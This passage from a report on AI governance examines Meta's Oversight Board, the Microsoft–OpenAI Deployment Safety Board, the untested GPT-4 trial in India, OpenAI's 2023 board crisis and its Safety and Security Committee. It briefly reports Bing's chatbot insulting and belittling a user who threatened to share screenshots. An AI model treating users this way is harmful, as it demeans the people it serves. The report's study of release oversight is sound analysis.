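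The bylaws published by the Oversight Board (2025) also protect members' positions. Meta helped recruit the first members, but the sitting members now vote on new ones, whom the trustees then appoint. Members serve three-year terms, up to a total of nine years. Removing a member requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the board and the trustees' agreement. Meta still has some indirect influence because it selects the trustees.

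For each case, Meta must give the board the post, its history and the reasons for the company's decision. The board can ask for more, but Meta may refuse if it decides that the information is not reasonably necessary or that legal, privacy or technical obstacles prevent sharing it. The board also cannot review content on some services, including WhatsApp and private messages.

When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta must carry out the ruling within seven days unless doing so could break the law. Meta must then check for identical posts in a similar context, but acts on them only if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. The board's recommendations about Meta's general rules are not binding, but Meta has to answer them publicly within 60 days.

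Even the binding rulings have a slightly uncertain legal basis. In an amendment to the trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta says it "intend[s] to follow" decisions on individual posts, which is weaker than the promise in the bylaws. So far this has not mattered in practice. The board's five-year review, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, said that Meta had kept its promise to honor these decisions.

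The Oversight Board can order Meta to take down an AI-generated video or recommend clearer labels for such videos, but it has no say over the release of Meta's AI models. In a 2026 open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*, the board offered AI companies its views on oversight, but the letter did not give it any new powers.

### How much of the advice Meta followed

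The Oversight Board and Meta both report that Meta has accepted most of the board's recommendations, but they count different things. The board's figures are in its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and the five-year review, and Meta's are in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

| Source | Recommendations | Share | What the share includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board, annual report | 317 | 74% | Changes made or in progress, and work Meta says it already does |
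| Oversight Board, five-year review | More than 300 | 75% | Recommendations the board describes as implemented |
| Meta | 326 | 80% | Recommendations Meta has committed to implement, or to explore whether it can |

The board's two percentages are so close that the five-year review probably also counts unfinished work. Meta's figure uses the loosest standard because it includes promises to explore a change, which can end with no change. None of the figures separates major reforms from small clarifications of the rules.

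An appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 89 recommendations. Of these, 21 (about 24%) were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term, and two would get no further updates. The completed share may not reflect Meta's overall record, because the list may omit recommendations it had finished earlier.

Some of the completed changes were substantial. The board made 32 recommendations after examining "cross-check", a program that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. This extra review could leave harmful posts up for weeks. Meta then reported that the time to resolve 90% of the program's review tasks had fallen by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023.

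The effect of other changes is harder to measure. The board had argued that Meta should allow an Iranian protest slogan against Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei because protesters used it to mean "down with" him, not as a threat. After Meta agreed, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% on the pages and accounts in the board's sample. The rise could have come from fewer removals or from growing protests.

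Meta has also refused some of the board's requests, including one to publish data on how accurately it enforces its rules against violence and incitement. The board is still willing to embarrass Meta, which funds it. In September 2026, it called the company's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*).

### The board's money and scope since 2025

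The board's work has expanded a little. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, written for Meta, Turner (2026) reported that the board would for the first time review the company's approach to disabling accounts. The board also agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes, which let users add context to posts, to more countries, and it decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement. The account reviews were a pilot, however, and Meta decides whether the board can review most new kinds of content or services.

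The Oversight Board's finances have become less secure. In late 2025 it was fully funded up to 2027. In May 2026 Carozza, a co-chair, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had committed enough to keep the board operating through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported from unnamed sources that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signaled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board.

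The two accounts can both be true, since an extension can come with a smaller budget. An irrevocable trust protects the money Meta has already paid but does not oblige it to pay more, so the board depends more on Meta's goodwill as that money is spent. Platformer's sources said that the trust might set up a new body to do similar work for other platforms. That would reduce its dependence on Meta, but according to the board's five-year review, no other platform had followed Meta's example.

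### Does advice work without binding power?

Outside panels at DeepMind Health, Axon and Meta have been useful even where they had no binding power. Meta's cross-check reforms came from Oversight Board recommendations that it could have refused, while the board's binding rulings mostly concern single posts. DeepMind Health fixed problems that its reviewers could not force it to fix. Both panels published their advice and later checked what the company had done about it, so ignoring the advice would have been visible.

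Publicity worked less well when the advice threatened the company's control. DeepMind Health could easily publish more contracts, but protecting its promises from Alphabet would have required Alphabet to give up some authority, and the reorganization happened before any such protection was in place. The case of Axon's drone falls in between. Smith reversed a decision he had publicly defended, but only after most of the board had quit and outsiders had joined the protest.

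Advice also takes time, which is a particular problem when a developer is releasing an AI model. Even an expedited case at the Oversight Board can take 30 days, and Meta then has another seven to act. A social media company can still restore or remove a post after that, but a developer cannot recall model weights that people have downloaded. In the Tarn example, testers find a serious flaw on Monday and the launch is on Friday. If Tarn's advisory panel had to give five working days' notice before publishing, as DeepMind Health's reviewers agreed to do, the public would hear of its objections only after the release.

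## What did the Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board do?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed OpenAI's most capable models before OpenAI or Microsoft deployed them. It had a more direct role in release decisions than the panels at DeepMind Health or Axon, because any model above an agreed level of capability was supposed to go through it first. But the two companies ran the board themselves, and in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. It is unclear whether the board still exists.

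### A review by two companies

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019. OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft built them into products such as the Bing search engine and offered them to other businesses. A flaw in a model could reach the public through either company, so both had a reason to check each model before release.

Microsoft (2023) gave the fullest public account of the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, before any law required such a review. They agreed that a model that reached certain capability thresholds had to go to the board before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in products built on it. Part of the board's job was to establish what a new model could do, which its developers often do not fully know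 when they finish training it.

For each review, staff at the two companies documented in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They added evaluations by outsiders where they thought it appropriate. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several frontier models this way, including GPT-4.

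Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of the product that used the model, checking whether the product team had added effective protections that the model itself lacked. In Bing Chat, these included content filters and links to sources. Microsoft also limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. For difficult questions, Microsoft had a Responsible AI Council, co-chaired by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

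### What the companies left out

Microsoft's paper did not name the board's members, say how many came from each company, or explain how they voted. In July 2024 OpenAI told a group of US senators that the board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The following month Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) quoted this to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked what the threshold was, how the board reached decisions, and who could veto a release or overrule a veto.

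How much each company could check the other depended on the voting rule. Suppose each had the same number of seats. If a release needed the consent of both sides, the more cautious company could have blocked it. If a simple majority was enough, one member who sided with the other company could have carried a release over the objections of everyone else on their own side. Under either rule, nobody on the board could have stopped a release that both companies wanted. The same was true of the board proposed in Project Mario, though it would have had independent members who could object.

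It is also unclear whether the companies' contract required the board's approval or whether getting it was only a working practice. If the contract required it, OpenAI could have accused Microsoft of a breach for going ahead without approval, though a legal fight with the company that supplied its computers and much of its money would have been risky. Otherwise, OpenAI could do little except complain.

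In principle, the board was independent of each company's product teams, which had to make their case to it in writing. This helps because a team that has spent a year on a product is badly placed to judge whether to delay it. But the board was not independent of the two companies, which had created it, could change its process whenever they both agreed to, and stood to gain from the releases it reviewed.

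### The test in India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using what it later described to Semafor as "earlier models". In 2022 it tested GPT-4 there through Bing, before OpenAI had released the model and before the DSB had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, made this public in June 2024 in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald also carried. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users. He said the board then did nothing to stop Microsoft from launching the new Bing more widely. In his experience, OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

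Fortune (2023) had described one such exchange over a year earlier. When an Indian user named Gupta suggested sharing screenshots of a hostile conversation, the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt" and Gupta "either delusional or paranoid". GPT-4 may not have produced these replies, since Microsoft had also tested older models in India. A few months later, after the wider launch, a New York Times journalist had a similarly disturbing conversation with the chatbot. Scott responded that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is a reasonable argument for testing with real users, but Microsoft's Indian users had apparently already run into the same behavior.

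Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's account. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. According to Shaw, Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a "predecessor" to the safety board reviewed and approved it. In response to the wider criticism, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing safe systems.

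Microsoft later admitted that it had used GPT-4 in India. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) places the admission after a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, but Warren and Trahan had already recorded it in August 2024. The admission makes Kokotajlo more credible, since he was right about the fact Microsoft had denied most firmly, but it does not settle his claim that the board did nothing afterwards. Shaw's mention of a predecessor also leaves some doubt about which body Microsoft bypassed, although Microsoft's 2023 paper said that the joint board's processes dated from 2021 and covered GPT-4.

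Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's summary, they found that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test and Microsoft had gone ahead anyway. If so, someone at OpenAI knew about the plan in advance, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's account that the board found out from reports of Bing's behavior. Perhaps the people who gave the advice did not tell the board. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

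OpenAI, too, had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on unreleased GPT-4 to its search engine, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. If the board needed both companies' consent, OpenAI's representatives could have delayed the launch. Shaw said the launch had approval, which implies that they dropped their objections, lost a vote, or never had the power to block it.

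### Did a harmless test matter?

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified about the Indian test in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful" so that people could rely on its safety processes.

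Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, which is a reason for some caution about her testimony. But when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded.

Her argument about precedent is good. A company that skips a safety review because it considers the model low-risk has assumed what the review was supposed to determine. Microsoft may have been right about GPT-4, but it could use the same reasoning to skip the review of a more dangerous model that it wrongly believed to be safe.

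A full review of every small experiment could slow down useful testing, but companies can write exceptions into their rules, as Google DeepMind has done for small releases to trusted testers. Microsoft's paper mentions no such exception, and the people in India were ordinary users who did not know they were trying GPT-4. The companies' rule covered downstream deployment as well as releases, so it would apply to putting an OpenAI model into Bing even if Microsoft had argued that a test is not a "release".

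### The approvals Helen Toner checked

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one of them.

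IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays a similar account that Farrow gave in 2026, in which Toner asked for documentation and found that the safety board had not approved the most controversial features. The two reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, and Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It is also unclear whether the safety board had refused the other two enhancements or had not considered them yet. Altman could have misunderstood an unfinished review, though a director would still want to know that it was unfinished.

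The episode reflects well on the joint board in one respect. If Hagey's account is right, its members considered the enhancements separately, did not approve all of them, and left records that someone could check. This is better evidence of real scrutiny than anything in Microsoft's paper.

But the records were of little use to OpenAI's directors while they depended on Altman to report the results. Similarly, Tasha McCauley, another director, heard about the Indian test informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it, according to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker investigation. The companies could have avoided both problems by sending the joint board's decisions directly to OpenAI's directors.

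McCauley described the wider problem in a video deposition played in court in May 2026. She had joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI's nonprofit structure could resist pressure from investors, the Piedmont Exedra reported, but that structure worked only if the leadership kept the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

Musk's lawyers also alleged at the trial that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance, testified that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he was giving his opinion of the lawyers' version of events, not confirming it. If GPT-4 Turbo did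 skip a review, one possible reason is that someone treated it as an update to GPT-4. Microsoft's paper did not explain how much a model had to change before it needed a new review.

### Who decides now

Neither company appears to have publicly described the DSB as part of its plans since OpenAI's letter to the senators in July 2024. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI named its Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group as the bodies overseeing its releases. The companies may have closed the DSB, or it may still meet without publicity.

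Microsoft has continued to run its own reviews. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases to the company's responsible AI experts in 2024. The experts could add requirements as well as recommendations. They reviewed every flagship model that Microsoft added to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft therefore still checked OpenAI's models, but it used its own employees to do so.

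Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, updated in February 2026, sets out a longer procedure for severe risks. Staff test Microsoft's most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities during training, after each main stage of training, and before deployment. They repeat the tests at least every six months. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, Microsoft must add safeguards that lower it to medium or low before deployment.

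Staff then send the results to the executive officers in charge of AI governance. In an accompanying recommendation, staff state that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do.

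Microsoft's internal auditors and board of directors oversee the framework, and employees can report concerns anonymously. Experts from outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in external evaluators. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. But nobody outside the company has to approve a release. For two of the five dangers in the framework, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, Microsoft was still working out how to test models and how much risk to accept.

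The framework does not mention OpenAI or the joint board, but this is only weak evidence that the board has closed. The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft develops itself. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. An OpenAI model that Microsoft only hosts or adds to a product would not meet that test, so Microsoft had little reason to describe the joint board in the framework.

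### The panel that would verify AGI

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed (in terms quoted by Willison, 2026) that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. An "AGI clause" in their original partnership would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare it early and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration.

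The panel was supposed to consist of outsiders, so in one sense it was more independent than the DSB. But it would decide only whether a system counted as AGI, and the consequences of that decision would be commercial. For example, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

If OpenAI declared that a model it had already released was AGI, Microsoft would lose some of its rights sooner if the panel agreed than if it disagreed. Customers could keep using the model either way, even if the panel's members thought it was dangerous. OpenAI could also avoid the panel by not declaring AGI. DeepMind's reported agreement with Google also depended on AGI, but it would have given an ethics board control of the technology.

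On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said their definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other cloud companies could now offer them.

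Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, concluded that the payments would no longer end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also read the phrase about technology progress as a reference to the AGI clause. The exclusivity that the clause would have ended is gone too. The panel's only possible remaining role concerns Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods, which depended on the panel under the October terms. It is less clear whether it still does.

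## What happened when OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power?

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. A law firm later confirmed that the board had the legal right to dismiss him. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and already held a license to OpenAI's technology. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman then left the board. The dispute was mainly about whether Altman had been honest with the board, which was not deciding whether to release any model at the time.

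### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but its leaders came to believe that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, which would limit the returns that investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

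OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap on investors' returns as a safeguard, since a company chasing unlimited returns might risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But investors who are still far below a cap of 100 times their investment gain from a profitable launch just as ordinary shareholders would.

The rules on control were stricter. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the aims of OpenAI's Charter. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those directors could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The paperwork highlighted this in a large purple box at the top.

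The directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Under the AGI clause in the Microsoft partnership, that decision could in principle have cut off the company's largest investor.

A majority of directors could add or remove members, and the board answered only to itself, according to *Non-profit motives*, a press analysis from November 2023. In 2019, five of the eight directors had come from outside the company. By November 2023, only three of the six had: Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. The others were Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. Removing Altman took four votes, so the three outsiders needed the vote of at least one executive.

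### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it added that it was willing to merge with such a project even if investors received nothing.

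The promise was meant to prevent a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions, but OpenAI's leaders would decide whether a rival shared their values, was careful enough and was close enough to building AGI. A company that has spent years competing with another laboratory can easily find reasons to doubt all three. The Charter gave nobody outside OpenAI a way to invoke the promise, and left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

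OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) found that they do not mention stepping aside for another project. OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this does not require it to stop competing.

### How the directors lost confidence in Altman

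Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a log of the 2026 trial (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of communication. The directors were also surprised to find that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. His reports on GPT-4's safety approvals and his silence about Microsoft's test in India added to their doubts.

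Some of OpenAI's executives also had complaints. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had written to Altman in September 2022 that constant panic and changing priorities were creating chaos. By some accounts, she later gave screenshots and other evidence to Sutskever, who wrote the board a 52-page memo (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

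### From the dismissal to the reinstatement

On Thursday, November 16, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. That evening, Altman received a text asking him to join a video call the next day.

On Friday, OpenAI (2023) announced the decision. The board said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered its ability to do its job. The directors also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that evening, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023).

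On Saturday, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything in the company's financial, safety or security practices. Microsoft publicly backed Murati. But its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had also completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar.

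On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices while he and the directors discussed his return. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Overnight, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new research unit.

By Monday morning, 505 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. Engadget's *What is going on with OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2023) reported that the number soon grew to nearly 700. By the evening, roughly 730 of about 770 employees (95%) had signed, according to Tech Brew (2023), and the number eventually passed 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, four days after signing Altman's dismissal, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it.

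The employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy existing OpenAI shares from employees and other investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more. A $1 billion sale would have averaged about $1.3 million per employee if employees had been the only sellers.

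Shortly after 10 p.m. on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, would chair the new board. Its other members were Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. McCauley, Sutskever and Toner left the board. The old board won some concessions, since Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their seats back and Altman accepted a review of the events.

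The change became official on November 29, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee. Nadella testified that he and his Microsoft colleagues had discussed 14 candidates for the board, and they vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He described their input as suggestions.

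### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board had accurately described its decision and its reasons. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

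The lawyers criticized the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

According to the summary, the board acted within its "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) took this to mean that the board should not have fired him. That is a stronger claim than the lawyers made, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it is not obliged to. The summary does not explain whether trust broke down because Altman had misled the directors or because they had misunderstood him.

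The review was not fully independent of the people it helped. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have called that deal into question. Because OpenAI published only a summary, outsiders cannot check the evidence. Zilis testified that this was what concerned her most about the affair. After the review, Altman returned to the board and three new directors joined.

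### What the witnesses said in 2026

Toner, testifying by video in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, said there was no single cause for Altman's removal. According to Fortune (2026), she described a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave similar reasons, and said she had doubted that the nonprofit was meaningfully overseeing the business just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Both were defending their own decision, but their argument requires showing only that they could not rely on Altman's reports, not that a particular product was dangerous.

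Murati described her concerns as "completely management related". She said that Altman undermined her and set executives against each other. But Futurism reported that she also described Altman telling her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by a safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This management problem also bears directly on whether OpenAI reviewed its models properly.

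Murati had nevertheless wanted Altman back. She testified that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust. Sutskever still thought a company could not achieve any grand goal if its executives lacked correct information, but he also criticized his fellow directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. He changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 9* (2026). By the time of the trial, he owned OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, so he had benefited greatly from the company's survival.

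Altman refused to concede that the board had fired him for lying. The Mendocino Voice reported that he blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members" and had grown the company beyond his expectations. Taylor was not a director in 2022 or most of 2023, so his testimony is evidence about how Altman treated the new board but cannot settle what Altman told Toner and McCauley.

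Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, who had his company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI to protect, called the board's handling of Altman's dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear account of what Altman had concealed. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported that he suspected some "jealousies" were involved.

The trial did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his claims, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled the question, because Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's move toward profit.

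### What the directors could not control

The directors kept their legal power throughout. After they removed Altman and Brockman, four directors remained, and when Sutskever changed sides, the other three still had a majority. They could have refused to resign and kept Shear as chief executive, but they might have had almost nobody left to run the company.

In the agreements with the purple boxes, employees had accepted that they might lose their shares for the sake of the mission, but that did not oblige them to keep working for a board they opposed. In their letter, they accused the board of undermining OpenAI's mission, and many probably believed this. Others may have cared more about the share sale or found it awkward not to sign when nearly all their colleagues had. The number of signatures does not show which reason mattered most.

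OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for most of what a frontier developer needs, including money and supercomputers. Microsoft had invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, with $10 billion in the last deal. In 2022 Nadella had written that it made no sense to spend so much and "not have control of destiny". Microsoft was able to put pressure on the board by offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, without cutting off the company's computers.

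Microsoft's license made the offer much more powerful. OpenAI's employees would have joined a company that could already use what they had built, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to leave their technology with Google. During the crisis, Nadella described Microsoft's position relative to OpenAI as "below them, above them, around them". At the trial he explained that he meant the technology, which Microsoft would still have had a stake in if OpenAI had collapsed.

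The directors therefore risked losing the oversight they were trying to protect. If they refused to reinstate Altman and the staff left, the same people could continue the same research at Microsoft, whose directors owed their duty to its shareholders. Reinstating him at least kept the work under a nonprofit. Some employees might have stayed at OpenAI rather than give up their shares, but the directors would have had to take a large risk to find out.

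The board's duty was to the mission, so there was also an argument for accepting a smaller and poorer OpenAI if the directors thought Altman could not be trusted with AGI. Murati texted Altman during the crisis that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted his "hand" off AGI. By Tuesday, however, the directors had agreed to a compromise.

### Would better preparation have changed the result?

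The directors greatly weakened their position by refusing to give specific reasons for firing Altman. At one meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors explained themselves or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that even Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they produced evidence of wrongdoing. Meanwhile, McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup".

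Secrecy before the dismissal was easier to justify. The directors had exactly the four votes they needed. If Altman had learned of the plan, he could have tied the board at three to three by winning back Sutskever alone, and Sutskever did change his mind within days. Nadella said a director should have contacted him first, but he might have used the warning to help Altman.

The board could still have had a detailed explanation ready for when Altman found out. It could also have made sure that Murati would defend the decision before relying on her to lead the company. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had contributed significantly to the dismissal, but Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team so. Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done this herself, but was waiting to see which side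 would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would largely decide it.

Employees would have found it harder to dismiss an explanation from Murati and Sutskever than one from three outside directors. It might have divided the staff, and if a few hundred people had been willing to stay, the board could have had a real chance of keeping Altman out. Waiting until the share sale closed, probably in December, would also have reduced the immediate cost to employees. But neither step would have removed Microsoft's license or its reasons to want Altman back, so even a well-prepared board could have lost.

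### Releases during the crisis

The directors were not trying to stop a launch. According to Fortune (2023), Shear wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety", and that he would not have taken the job without their support for commercializing OpenAI's models. The company kept releasing products even after the board replaced the chief executive twice in three days. On November 21, while the two sides were still negotiating, OpenAI made ChatGPT's voice feature available to free users.

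Earlier releases were still part of the dispute. Toner learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If the release had needed the directors' approval, Altman would have had to tell them about it beforehand, and they could have asked for more testing without threatening anyone's job. The directors had formal control of the whole company but no routine role in its release decisions. When they decided they could no longer trust Altman's reports, they tried to replace him.

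## Can OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stop a release?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formal authority to stop a release, and it has delayed several. In October 2025 OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that the committee would have a right of approval and could halt a model even when the company's own rules allowed the launch. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two delays. But the most serious known failure of OpenAI's safeguards, disclosed in July 2026, happened during internal testing, and it is unclear whether the committee knew about the warning signs.

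### From advisers to overseers

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, about six months after it reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The remaining five members were employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for OpenAI.

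After the 90 days, OpenAI replaced most of the members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new committee as an independent board committee chaired by Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Altman, Taylor and the employees left.

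Executives would now brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It had already reviewed the evaluations of o1, then a new model. But the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", so it was unclear who would prevail if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not.

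### The powers in the restructuring agreements

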